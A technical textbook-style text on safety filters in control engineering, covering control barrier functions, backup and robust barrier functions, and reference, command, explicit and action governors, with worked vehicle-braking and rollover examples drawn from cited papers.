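The distance to the obstacle, D, would be a simpler barrier function, but its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the braking input. Braking affects D only by changing the speed, so the input first appears in the second derivative of D. Control engineers say that this barrier has relative degree two.

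A common remedy is to stack two barrier conditions. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, set out the general form. For the vehicle, the first condition on D is −v ≥ −γ₁D, or v ≤ γ₁D. Now treat the slack in this condition, γ₁D − v, as a second barrier function. Its rate of change is b − γ₁v, which does contain the braking, and its own barrier condition is

b ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂D

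If the vehicle starts with v ≤ γ₁D, the second condition preserves this inequality, which keeps D from becoming negative. This argument holds if the brakes can always deliver b.

With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and a speed of 6 m/s, the filter first acts 6 m from the obstacle, and braking peaks at 4.4 m/s², within the limit of 5 m/s². At 15 m/s it first acts at 15 m, but the vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop, so a collision is already inevitable. A tenth of a second later, the required braking exceeds 5 m/s² and the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the software then falls back on full braking, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, a failure that tests at only 6 m/s would not reveal.

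*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate only has to be positive where the machine starts and negative where there is danger. It is valid if every state with h ≥ 0 also has an input *within the limits* that satisfies the barrier condition. The distance D is only a candidate, but the original h = D − v²/10 is valid because full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition for any α.

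The set where a valid h is non-negative is always control invariant. Conversely, given some smoothness, a function that describes a control invariant set is valid for a steep enough α. Engineers who use the barrier condition therefore still have to find a safe set, as in the previous section. Chen's group observe that many published filters skip this step by assuming unlimited force or, equivalently, that the computer sets the speed directly. These filters can work on slow machines, but their safety then depends on tuning.

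For some systems, engineers can check in advance whether the program will have a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the flat-sided region of states in which it does, and how to use linear programs to certify a chosen region and pick the last gain, here γ₂. The paper also identifies obstructions that no value of that gain removes. The vehicle has one, because when v = γ₁D, the required braking is γ₁v whatever γ₂ is. At 6 m/s, the brakes therefore suffice only if γ₁ is at most 0.83. That limit keeps the vehicle at least 7.2 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, twice its stopping distance, and widening the safe set requires a better h.

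Sum-of-squares programming, a way of proving that a polynomial is never negative, can search for a valid h when the equations of motion are polynomials. Chen and colleagues note that the method scales poorly.

### Backup barrier functions

Chen and colleagues' own answer is to get h from a backup controller. The engineer supplies a small control invariant set, such as the vehicle at rest, and a controller that leads there. The computer then simulates this controller from the present state over the next T seconds and defines

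h(x) = the smaller of (i) the smallest margin to any limit during the simulation and (ii) the margin by which the final state lies inside the small set

If h is non-negative, the backup controller would bring the machine to the small set without breaking a limit. The states with this property form a control invariant set, usually much larger than the small one. For the vehicle with full braking as backup, the distance is smallest when it stops, so h is again D − v²/10.

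This resembles model predictive shielding, which also simulates a backup controller. The shield makes a yes-or-no decision, however, and the filter needs to know how the present input would change the simulated future. It therefore computes the sensitivity of each simulated state to the present one and imposes a separate barrier condition at each simulated time. For the vehicle, let D(τ) be the distance it would have left after τ seconds of full braking. With α(h) = 2h, the condition for that time is

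τ(b − 5) ≥ −2D(τ)

The strictest of these conditions is the one for the moment of stopping, and it reproduces b = 5(1 − 2h/v).

The formula also shows why the program always has a solution. If the vehicle brakes fully now, it does what the simulation assumed, so the simulated future does not change. The left side is then zero for every τ, and the right side is never positive inside the set, so the conditions hold. In general, the backup controller's own input satisfies all the conditions and stays within the actuators' limits by design.

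At every step, the computer has to simulate the machine and solve an optimization problem with many constraints. The method also excludes some safe states, and a poor backup controller gives a small safe set. Chen and colleagues compared the method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and found that, in many practical problems, a good backup controller gives a set close to the largest safe set.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, reduce the computation for aerospace vehicles with limited computers. Their filter blends the proposed input with the backup input, using a formula for the best mixture instead of a quadratic program. They prove that the result is safe within the input bounds, and demonstrate it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft.

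### Allowing for disturbances

The standard condition assumes an exact model. If designers know a bound on the disturbance, they can require the condition to hold in the worst case:

ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every disturbance d within the bound

Suppose a downhill slope can add up to 0.5 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration. The old h is no longer valid, because staying on the edge would take 5.5 m/s² of braking. With 4.5 m/s² of dependable deceleration, the robust version is h = D − v²/9. At 6 m/s the stopping distance grows from 3.6 to 4 m, and with γ = 2 the filter first acts at 7.3 m instead of 6.6 m. The filter applies this extra caution even on level ground, where it is unnecessary.

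Backup barrier functions need a similar allowance at every simulated time. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) bounds how far the disturbed machine could drift from the simulated path and requires at least that much extra margin. Such a bound usually grows with time, which limits how far ahead the simulation is useful. A backup controller that makes neighbouring paths converge can keep the bound nearly constant.

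Often nobody knows a bound on the disturbance. Input-to-state safety provides a weaker guarantee for this case. The machine may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, prefers the name disturbance-to-state safety, because the "input" is the disturbance, not the control input.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) gives a simple recipe, which is to add the vector a to an input that is already safe. This extra push always raises h. If an unknown error of size m corrupts the input, the push contributes ‖a‖² to ḣ and the error takes away at most ‖a‖m. The difference is never less than −m²/4, so

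ḣ ≥ −γh − m²/4

and h can settle no lower than −m²/(4γ). With γ = 2 and brakes that deliver 1 m/s² less than commanded, the vehicle's h could fall to −0.125 m. A larger γ tightens this bound.

The calculation assumes that the actuator can apply more force. On the edge of the largest safe set the brakes are already fully on, so the bound does not apply there. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses input-to-state safety and actuator limits together. Input-to-state safety has worked in practice on an automated semi-trailer truck described by Wabersich and colleagues, whose filter used it to cope with brake dynamics missing from its model.

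Even without a robust design, acting early can make a failure less severe. On the wet road of the first section, the vehicle with the guard hits the obstacle at 3.8 m/s. With the ordinary filter and γ = 2, the vehicle starts braking 6.6 m from the obstacle, reaches the limit of its brakes at 3.5 m and hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The filter had enough room to prevent the collision, because the vehicle needed only 6 m to stop, but the filter braked too gently at first.

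### Getting stuck

A filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. For example, a robot that can move in any direction on a flat floor might head straight for a target behind a round pillar. If the robot, the centre of the pillar and the target are exactly in line, the filter cancels the robot's forward motion at the pillar and adds no sideways motion, because safety doesn't require any. The robot stops there permanently, at an equilibrium that the controller alone would not have.

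Mestres and colleagues characterise these points, assuming a controller that, without the filter, would bring the machine to its target from anywhere. The unwanted equilibria then all lie on the edge of the safe set, at points where the motion under the controller points out of the set in exactly the direction that the filter can cancel. Their locations do not depend on α or on which h the designer uses to describe the set, so changing γ does not remove them.

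How much this matters depends on whether the equilibrium attracts nearby states. The robot at the pillar is at a saddle point, so a slight displacement to either side grows and the robot slides round. Noise is usually enough to free it. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, the number of unwanted equilibria is always odd, 2l − 1 for some l, and l of them are saddles. The pillar is the case l = 1. When l is larger, some of the equilibria can attract all nearby states. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where such an equilibrium exists for every stabilising controller.

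They also show that a filtered machine can circle forever in a limit cycle or move off without bound. Under mild assumptions, tuning the filter's parameters can keep the motion bounded and, in systems with two state variables, also rule out limit cycles. Every path then ends at the target or at an unwanted equilibrium, so designers can find all the possible outcomes by solving an equation. To remove an unwanted equilibrium, they have to change the controller, the weights on the inputs or the shape of the set.

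### Hidden instability

The barrier function may describe only part of the machine. Choi and colleagues show that the rest can diverge while h stays comfortably positive. Their simplest example has three state variables and one input:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

In this example, a is a number and the safety limit is x₁ ≥ 0. An ordinary linear controller stabilises the system for both a = −1 and a = 1. The filter uses the stacked conditions with gains 2 and 3, so it keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at zero or above.

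The sum of these two quantities is 3x₁ + x₂, the term that drives x₃, so the filter ensures that x₁ and x₂ can only push x₃ upwards. If a = −1, x₃ decays by itself and the system settles. If a = 1, a positive x₃ grows at least as fast as e^t. The controller could bring x₃ down by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, but the filter prevents this. In the simulation, x₁ stays within its limit throughout, while x₃ diverges.

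In control theory, a system is minimum phase if its hidden part settles when the controlled output is held at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt this condition to filters, whose output only has to stay non-negative. For linear systems with one input, the two conditions are the same, and the filtered state can remain bounded only if the hidden part is stable by itself. If it is not, they say the designer must not use the filter.

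Nonlinear systems give the filter more freedom. In another simulation, a plain filter kept a pole on a cart within 60° of upright but let the cart drift away. Choosing inputs meant to steady the cart's hidden motion as well stopped the drift with γ = 10 but not with γ = 2, because the filter has to respond faster than that motion. This favors a larger γ, although a smaller one gives smoother braking.

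A second actuator can also solve the problem. Choi and colleagues added a torque between the cart and the pole, and included a stability constraint for the cart in the quadratic program. The pole then reached its target of 55° without exceeding 60°, and the cart stayed in place. Their analysis assumes unlimited inputs, so none of these remedies is guaranteed to work on a machine with weak actuators.

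### Short-sightedness

The filter makes the smallest correction at each instant, but these corrections can add up to more than necessary. Wabersich and colleagues computed an ideal filter for their pendulum that was given all future requests. It overrode the hostile input for the first 1.8 s and then did not need to intervene again, whereas the ordinary filters kept correcting for much of the six seconds the input lasted.

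Krstic calls the standard filter myopic and proves that doubling its correction makes it optimal over an infinite time. If a machine is 1 m from a wall and the controller proposes approaching at 3 m/s, the standard filter with γ = 1 reduces this to 1 m/s, a correction of 2 m/s. The doubled correction is 4 m/s, so the machine backs away at 1 m/s. The doubled filter optimises an objective that rewards distance from danger as well as following the controller's commands, so it is a poor choice for a designer who mainly wants fewer interventions.

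Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, propose a filter aimed at exactly that. They define the cost-to-go of a state as the smallest total of squared corrections that the filter will need from there on, and train a neural network W to estimate it. The quadratic program's barrier condition stays as it is. A second condition discourages inputs that make future corrections expensive:

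W(next state) − W(present state) + ‖u − u_proposed‖² ≤ tolerance + slack

With a perfect W and a tolerance of zero, only the best inputs would satisfy the second condition without slack. The program can always add slack to this condition, with a penalty, so the condition can never make the program infeasible. The barrier condition allows no slack, so a badly trained network can waste effort but cannot make the filter unsafe, provided that the barrier function is valid and the model is correct.

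They tested it on a simulated quadrotor that flies past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting points that the network had not seen.

| Filter | Mean total correction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| standard barrier-function filter | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| with learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| predictive, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25 ms |

The learned cost-to-go cut the mean total by 49.5%, and the total fell for every starting point. Two more networks, trained from different random initial values, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. All the flights were safe and reached the goal. In the flight that Autenrieb and colleagues describe in detail, the smallest clearance rose from 6 to 22 cm. This was because the filter steered aside early, while the proposed input was still permissible and the standard filter left it unchanged.

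The saving is specific to this setting. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and the network learned the cost of correcting one controller. If engineers retrain that controller, the barrier condition still holds, but the estimates in W may be out of date.

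## Command governors: limiting the target instead of the input

A command governor changes only the target sent to a stable inner loop. If the target stays constant, the loop brings the machine to rest at a state that matches it. An operator or planner requests a target r, the governor issues a target g, and the inner controller steers the machine towards g. If r is harmless, g = r.

Engineers often choose a governor because they want to keep their existing controller. In *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors*, Kolmanovsky and Li describe the usual situation, in which the controller tracks its target well but does not account for limits, which now matter because the system is expected to be more agile. A filter that smooths every request could also keep the system within its limits, but it would slow down requests that were already safe.

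Researchers use "reference governor" for the whole family and "command governor" for one algorithm within it. Below, "governor" alone means any member of the family.

### The maximal output admissible set

A governor needs to know which targets are safe from the present state. The maximal output admissible set contains the answer:

O∞ = all pairs (g, x) for which a machine that starts in state x, with its target held at g forever, never breaks a limit

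The "outputs" are the limited quantities, written y. They can include the control input, because the inner controller computes it from x and g.

For a linear loop in discrete time, with x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bg and y(k) = Cx(k) + Dg, the output k steps ahead is

y(k) = CAᵏx + C(I − A)⁻¹(I − Aᵏ)Bg + Dg

Because the loop is stable, Aᵏ shrinks to zero and the output approaches a resting value that depends only on g. Each future step adds one more condition, so the full list is infinite. Garone and colleagues make it finite by requiring the resting value to lie inside the limits by a small margin. Once the response has almost settled, it can no longer break a limit, and later steps need no check. If the limits are flat, the computer can prepare the whole list in advance:

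H_x x + H_g g ≤ s

The price is that the governor never fully grants a request that lies exactly on a limit.

### The scalar reference governor

The simplest governor chooses a single number κ at each step:

g(k) = g(k−1) + κ (r(k) − g(k−1)), with 0 ≤ κ ≤ 1

The governor chooses the largest κ for which the new target and the current state form a pair in the set. With κ = 1 the request passes unchanged, and with κ = 0 the previous target stays in place. An early version scaled the request, g = κr, but researchers abandoned it because it could oscillate.

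For an example, let the vehicle of the earlier sections stand still 8 m from the obstacle. Its position p is −8 m, and the limit is p ≤ 0. The inner controller is a position loop with a natural frequency of 1 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.5, which means that

acceleration = (g − p) − v

where v is the speed. The acceleration must stay within 5 m/s² in either direction. The planner requests r = 0.

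From rest, this loop overshoots a new target by a fraction e^(−π × 0.5/√(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.163 of the distance travelled. If the governor passed the request on, the vehicle would run 1.3 m past the limit, and the loop would demand 8 m/s² at the start. The two limits restrict the first target as follows:

- Position: g + 0.163(g + 8) ≤ 0, so g ≤ −1.12 m.
- Acceleration: it is largest at the start, when it equals g + 8. This must not exceed 5, so g ≤ −3 m.

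The acceleration limit is the stricter one. The governor issues −3 m, and κ = (−3 + 8)/8 = 0.625.

Half a second later the vehicle is moving, so the result of the calculation changes. The table ignores the small margin at rest and follows a governor that updates every 0.5 s.

| Time | Position | Speed | Highest target, acceleration limit | Highest target, position limit | Target issued | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
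| 0 s | −8.00 m | 0 m/s | −3.00 m | −1.12 m | −3.00 m | 0.625 |
| 0.5 s | −7.48 m | 1.9 m/s | −0.59 m | −1.10 m | −1.10 m | 0.63 |
| 1.0 s | −6.10 m | 3.4 m/s | above 0 | −1.10 m | −1.10 m | 0 |
| 3.5 s | −0.05 m | 0.4 m/s | above 0 | −1.10 m | −1.10 m | 0 |
| 4.0 s | −0.02 m | −0.2 m/s | above 0 | −0.02 m | −0.02 m | 0.98 |

The governor holds the target at −1.10 m from 1.0 s to 3.5 s, and the vehicle overshoots it, just touching the limit at about 3.8 s. The governor can then raise the target almost to 0. Garone and colleagues prove that the issued target reaches a constant request in finite time if the request lies inside the limits with the required margin. From then on, the inner loop works as if there were no governor.

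With flat limits, κ needs no search. Each inequality in the list that the request would tighten gives an upper bound,

κ ≤ (s − h_x x − h_g g(k−1)) / (h_g (r − g(k−1)))

and the governor takes the smallest bound, or 1 if all are larger. For the acceleration limit above, this is 5/8.

A nonlinear loop has no such list, so the computer simulates the response to a trial target and halves the range of κ after each trial. With disturbances, each trial target needs many simulations. Ossareh, Shayne and Chevalier (2025), in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor*, ran these simulations in parallel for a model of a car's hydrogen fuel cell, using 8,192 random disturbance sequences of 1,024 steps each. A graphics processor was up to a thousand times faster than a single processor core. The random sample gives confidence but does not cover every possible disturbance. The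 paper also does not prove that the governor will always find a solution, leaving that to future work.

### The command governor

With several targets, a single κ slows them all by the same factor. Suppose the vehicle also has to move 2 m sideways, using an independent loop with no position limit. The scalar governor would apply κ = 0.625 in both directions and allow only 1.25 m of sideways movement, although the full 2 m is safe.

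The command governor chooses all the targets directly. At each step it solves

minimise (g − r)ᵀQ(g − r)

subject to H_x x + H_g g ≤ s

The matrix Q sets how much a deviation in each target matters. The command governor solves a quadratic program, as a barrier-function filter does, but the unknowns are targets instead of inputs. In the example, it issues −3 m forwards and 2 m sideways. With only one target, it gives the same result as the scalar governor, as long as the previous target is still safe.

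The command governor is also easier to start. The scalar governor must be given a safe initial target, whereas the command governor's quadratic program finds one if any exists.

Engineers can save computing time by solving the program in advance for every combination of x and r, because the solution follows a linear formula within each region of those values. During operation, the computer only has to find the right region and apply its formula. Garone and colleagues note that this approach prevents changes to the model or limits during operation, and that a large problem can need so many regions that solving it online is faster.

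An extended command governor plans a constant target plus a temporary part that fades to zero. This extra freedom gives a faster response, especially when actuators can change only slowly, and lets the governor start safely from more states, but it also makes the optimization problem larger.

### The explicit reference governor

The explicit reference governor needs no optimisation. It moves the target continuously according to

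ġ = Δ(x, g) · ρ(r, g)

The navigation field ρ gives the direction in which the target should move. The dynamic safety margin Δ sets how fast it may go. *Spacecraft Attitude Control with Nonconvex Constraints* (2019) interprets Δ as the distance between the limits and the path that the machine would follow if the target stopped moving now. (The same quantity can serve as a barrier function, as *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains.)

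Garone and Nicotra (2014), in *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints*, compute the margin from a Lyapunov function E(x, g), the energy-like quantity from the section on guards. While the target is constant, E cannot rise. They find a bound Γ(g) such that E ≤ Γ(g) rules out any broken limit, and set

Δ = k(Γ(g) − E(x, g)), with a gain k > 0

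Their full formula has further terms that stop the target smoothly and keep it away from the limits.

The system stays safe because E never exceeds Γ. If E reaches Γ, Δ is zero and the target stops, so Γ stays constant and E cannot rise. As the machine continues to settle, E falls below Γ, Δ becomes positive and the target moves again. *Explicit Reference Governor for the Constrained Control of Time-Delayed Linear Systems* (2017) uses this argument to show that the target eventually reaches any constant request that stays at least a small distance, the static safety margin, from the limits.

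For the vehicle's position loop, let e = p − g. A suitable function is

E = e² + ev + v²

With a constant target, Ė = −E, so E falls by 63% every second. If E is quadratic, E = zᵀPz with z = (e, v), and a limit is flat, Garone and Nicotra give the best bound in closed form:

Γ = (margin to the limit at rest)² / (cᵀP⁻¹c)

Here c contains the coefficients of z in the limit. For both of the vehicle's limits, the denominator is 4/3, so the position limit gives Γ = 0.75g² and the acceleration limit gives Γ = 0.75 × 5² = 18.75. The governor uses the smaller of the two.

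At the start, E is zero and the target moves at 18.75k metres per second. E grows as the target gets ahead of the vehicle. Even with an extremely high gain, the target would stop at −4.29 m until the vehicle caught up.

| Limit | Highest first target, exact prediction | Highest first target, Lyapunov bound |
|---|---|---|
| position | −1.12 m | −4.29 m |
| acceleration | −3.00 m | −3.67 m |

The explicit governor is more conservative because the Lyapunov bound covers every state with the same E, including some that the vehicle will never reach. But the governor needs only a few multiplications per step.

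A computer can only change the target in steps, so *Constraint Control of a Boom Crane System* (2021) adds a check. The governor predicts the crane's state one step ahead under the new target and issues that target only if the safety margin will still be positive. The crane's navigation field combines a pull towards the request with a push away from the limits. If the Lyapunov function is valid only near the resting state, designers need a second margin to keep the machine in that region, and *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) includes one. Finding a Lyapunov function is often harder than adding this margin.

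### Keeping the last target

All these governors fall back on the last target if no new one is safe. This works because the governor used O∞ to check, when it issued that target, that the machine could hold it safely forever. One step later, the machine is further along the path the governor predicted, so the target is still safe.

This fallback also lets engineers delete nearly redundant inequalities and tighten the others to compensate, which can cut the online computation tenfold, according to Garone and colleagues. The resulting smaller set may no longer be invariant, so at some steps the governor may find no target in it. The last target is still safe, because it came from within O∞.

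The argument still holds under bounded disturbances if designers tighten the limits at each predicted step by the largest deviation that disturbances could have caused by then. In the vehicle's loop, a disturbance acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction can move the vehicle at most 0.69 m from its undisturbed path, even with the worst timing. The governor then keeps the target at or below −0.69 m. The first target also falls from −3 to −3.5 m, and κ falls from 0.625 to 0.56.

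Suppose the push is twice the assumed bound, a steady 1 m/s² towards the obstacle. With the target at −0.69 m, the vehicle would come to rest 0.31 m beyond the limit and stay there while the target was unchanged. A target of −1 m would bring it back to the limit, but the scalar governor cannot issue that target because it searches only between the last target and the request.

Some disturbances, such as turbulence, are usually modeled without a hard bound. In *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor*, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2020) assume normally distributed disturbances and require each limit to hold with a chosen probability. For a probability of 99%, the predicted mean must stay at least 2.33 standard deviations inside the limit. Their governor can also reset the inner controller's memory, such as an accumulated error, which makes more starting states recoverable.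 If it finds no solution, it holds the last target and lets the controller run without a reset, and the probability guarantee still holds. The guarantee applies to each instant separately, so the chance of at least one violation during a long run is greater than 1%.

### Preventing vehicle rollover

Bencatel, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance*, tested the fallback on a simulated sport utility vehicle with a mass of 2,000 kg. The driver's steering angle is the request, and the governor sends a modified angle to an active steering system. The limited quantity is the load transfer ratio:

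(vertical load on the right wheels − vertical load on the left wheels) / weight

At +1 or −1, one side carries all the weight and the wheels on the other side are about to lift. Most of the tests used a limit of 0.99.

The test used a standard manoeuvre from the US road safety agency, in which the driver steers one way, then the other, and briefly holds the wheel there. The largest steering angle ranged from 10 to 160 degrees. Without a governor, an angle of 150 degrees lifted the wheels by about 240 mm.

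Bencatel and colleagues compared three governors: a scalar governor that uses linear models, an extended command governor, and a scalar governor that simulates the full nonlinear vehicle. They scored effectiveness as 100% for no wheel lift and 0% for a lift of 50 mm. With accurate measurements, all three scored over 99%, so the wheels lifted less than 0.5 mm even when the driver's steering would have rolled the vehicle over without a governor.

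| Governor | Typical time per update |
|---|---|
| scalar, linear models | about 5 ms |
| extended command governor | about 5 ms |
| scalar, nonlinear simulation | about 160 ms |

The simulated controller updates every 10 ms. The linear scalar governor always met this deadline, but the extended one sometimes took about 20 ms. The nonlinear governor was far too slow in the software used, and even with the tenfold speed-up expected from a faster programming language, it would still take about 16 ms. An explicit governor was not possible because there was no Lyapunov function for the vehicle.

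A vehicle near rollover behaves very differently from one driving straight, so a governor using a linear model made for straight driving restricted the driver too much. The improved governor switches between linear models made for several steering angles. It also measures the current difference between the model's output and the vehicle's, and holds that difference constant in its predictions.

The remaining errors sometimes left the linear governor with no solution, and Bencatel and colleagues compared several responses:

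- Keeping the last steering angle let the load transfer ratio pass 100% for a moment.
- Loosening all the limits just enough to find a solution did not prevent this violation either.
- Dropping the limits for the next few steps let the vehicle roll over.
- Letting the governor reduce the steering angle towards zero, even if the driver did not, kept the ratio within bounds in the same test.

The governor with the last rule still exceeded the ratio slightly in another run, but the vehicle's roll stayed well under control.

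Measurement errors mattered most for the roll angle. Errors of 10% (one standard deviation) hardly changed effectiveness. With errors of 20% and steering angles above 140 degrees, the linear scalar governor could fail almost completely, with an average lift of about 45 mm. The other two governors were much less affected. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and most of it from a single manoeuvre.

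### When the model changes

An adaptive controller revises its model of the machine while running. This can invalidate the last target even if nothing pushes on the machine.

Suppose there is no acceleration limit, so the governor's first target for the resting vehicle is −1.12 m. New data then show that the damping ratio is 0.3, not 0.5. The predicted overshoot rises from 16% to 37%, and the vehicle would now run about 1.4 m past the limit. The highest safe target is now −2.17 m, but the scalar governor can only set targets in the range from −1.12 m to 0, so no value of κ is safe, including κ = 0.

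Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, address this problem. Dynamic mode adaptive control fits a linear model to recent measurements at every step and recalculates the controller from it. Their governor uses the latest model and works as follows:

1. Freeze the present model and controller, and predict 200 steps ahead for each of 21 trial targets.
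2. If some targets satisfy all the predicted limits, choose the one closest to the request.
3. If none does, choose the target with the smallest total squared violation, with a slight preference for targets close to the request.
4. Repeat the search twice on a finer grid around the best target.

The search range extends below the last target, so the governor can lower the target. Oveissi and Goel tested the governor on a linear system, a nonlinear oscillator and a simulated fluid equation with 100 state variables, of which the controller measured seven. In the oscillator and fluid tests, there were periods when no target satisfied every predicted limit. Even so, the limited quantity approached its bound without crossing it in all three tests. They do not prove that the limits will hold in general or that the loop will remain stable. An error in the changing model can also make a dangerous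 target look safe, and a wider search cannot correct that.

An adaptive controller can keep the guarantee if its errors have a proven bound. Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties*, use a controller that estimates an unknown force and cancels it. They prove a bound on how far the real machine can deviate from a fixed model, and tighten the governor's limits by that distance. The governor's model never changes, so keeping the last target remains safe. The proof requires known bounds on the size of the unknown force and on how fast it varies with the state and with time. The force must also act where the control input acts, so that the controller can cancel it.

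### Where a learned component can sit

A learned planner can supply the governor's requests. The safety proof holds for any request r, so the planner can be an unverified neural network. A bad request can still waste time. If the planner requests a position beyond the limit, the scalar governor moves the target as far as it safely can along the line to that position, and the machine waits where the target stops.

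Using a command governor is much harder when the learned controller is inside the loop. O∞ depends on both the machine and its controller, so each retraining changes the set. The loop may also be unstable. If training gave the vehicle's loop a slightly negative damping ratio, any small motion would grow into an ever larger oscillation around a constant target, and keeping the last target would not protect the vehicle. Someone would first have to prove that the loop is stable, which again requires verifying the network.

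Simulation can support such a stability claim but does not usually prove it. In one example, Kolmanovsky and Li used a conventional controller whose loop is stable only from some starting points. They simulated many combinations of target and state for 30 s, and marked a combination as safe if the system settled within 0.01 of the target without exceeding an overshoot limit. They then fitted four polytopes well inside the safe points. The resulting governor kept the system stable for a requested target that would otherwise have made it diverge. However, this approach assumes that the system behaves as expected for combinations between the simulated points.

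Engineers can also learn the model from data and derive the controller from it. *Safe Autonomous Navigation for Systems with Learned SE(3) Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2021) does this with a model that describes a robot's motion in terms of its energy. The governor moves along the planned path only as fast as an energy-based safety margin allows. The learned equations have a known structure, which makes a stability proof feasible, but the proof applies to the real robot only if the equations are accurate enough.

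Finally, the governor can learn which targets are safe. Kolmanovsky and Li describe a version that experiments on the machine without breaking a limit. It requires an upper bound, set in advance, on how steeply the largest deviation from the resting state can grow with a change of target. Suppose engineers know only that the vehicle's deviation is at most twice the change. From rest at −8 m, the governor can safely try a change of 4 m. It measures a deviation of 4.65 m, which leaves 3.35 m of the original 8 m. Each further metre of change can add at most 2 m of deviation, so from the same starting point it can next try 5.67 m, and then 6.37 m. The changes approach 6.88 m, which corresponds to the −1.12 m that an exact model would give. Learning can stop at any time, but stopping earlier leaves the governor more cautious. If the assumed bound is too low, safety is no longer guaranteed.

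### The action governor

An action governor makes it possible to keep a learned controller in the loop and still use an output admissible set. Despite its name, it sits after the controller and changes the input, like a barrier-function filter. In Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, engineers first design a simple nominal controller that stabilises the machine, and compute O∞ for that controller. The learned controller then proposes inputs, and at each step the action governor solves

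minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖

subject to

- the present state and u are within their limits
- for every disturbance within the bound, the next state forms a pair in O∞ with at least one target

For linear systems, the proof that this problem always has a solution again uses a safe target. If the next state has a safe target, the nominal controller could track it from there without breaking a limit, so the input it would apply is a valid choice at the next step. This guarantees that a safe input is available even if the nominal controller never runs.

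The choice of nominal controller determines how much freedom the learned controller has. Suppose the nominal controller is the vehicle's position loop. At 6 m/s, the ideal stopping distance is 3.6 m, but the loop needs 3.84 m even with the best constant target, because it brakes at 5 m/s² only briefly. The action governor therefore intervenes about a quarter of a metre earlier than necessary. A nominal controller that brakes harder for longer would let it intervene later.

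For nonlinear systems, Li and colleagues relax the invariance requirement. The machine may leave the stored set under the nominal controller, as long as it breaks no limit and eventually returns. If the optimisation has no solution while the machine is outside the set, the nominal controller takes over with the last safe target. Because the stored set depends only on the nominal controller, engineers can keep training the learned controller while the machine runs.

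## How the three layers relate and when each fits

The three layers share most of their mathematics. A governor's safety margin can serve as a barrier function, a guard's safe set can be converted into one, and a barrier function can steer a governor. Engineers can therefore often reuse work from one layer in another.

### A governor's margin is a barrier function

Freire and Nicotra prove in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* that the explicit governor's dynamic safety margin Δ(x, g) is a barrier function for a larger system whose state is x and g together. This system's inputs are the machine's input u and the target's velocity w.

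The proof must show that wherever Δ ≥ 0, some allowed pair (u, w) satisfies Δ̇ ≥ −α(Δ). It uses the inner controller's own input and w = 0, which holds the target still. This input is within the actuators' limits because Δ covers those limits too. At the edge, where Δ = 0, Δ cannot fall while the target is still, by the definition of a margin. Further inside, Δ may fall, but its maximum rate of fall shrinks to zero towards the edge, so some α allows for it. This step requires a smooth Δ and a closed, bounded set of safe pairs. If the margin comes from a Lyapunov function, Δ never falls while the target is still, so any α works.

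A filter can then choose both inputs at once:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² + η‖w − ρ‖²

subject to Δ̇ ≥ −α(Δ) and u within the actuators' limits

Here ρ is the velocity at which the target would ideally move, and η sets how much matching it matters. This program always has a solution, even if the actuators are weak or the input acts late, the two main difficulties with hand-made barrier functions. The inner controller guarantees a solution but never has to run, so a learned controller can propose u.

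Take the vehicle with the position loop from the previous section. It is 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, with its target 2 m from the obstacle. The Lyapunov function E and its bound Γ are then both 3, so Δ = 0. For this state the barrier condition simplifies to

u + w ≤ 0

where u is the acceleration. The explicit governor stops the target, and the loop brakes at 1 m/s². The new filter could let the vehicle coast with the target still, or accelerate at 1 m/s² while the target retreats at 1 m/s. If the learned controller proposes 1 m/s², the ideal target velocity is 2 m/s and η = 0.1, the filter issues 0.73 m/s² and moves the target back at 0.73 m/s.

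Freire and Nicotra compared this filter with three alternatives in simulation. Their first system has a single state that grows without bound once it passes about 1.27, because the actuator is then too weak to bring it back. The stated limit on the state is 2, and the target is 1.5.

- A candidate barrier function that encoded only the limit of 2 failed when its program ran out of solutions. With enough tuning it lasted the first 10 seconds, but it performed poorly and had no guarantee after that.
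- A backup barrier function with a 1 s simulation did almost as well as the new filter. A much shorter simulation made it cautious, and a much longer one made it fail, because small numerical errors near the point of no return sent the predicted path to infinity.
- The explicit governor was safe but followed the desired behaviour less closely.

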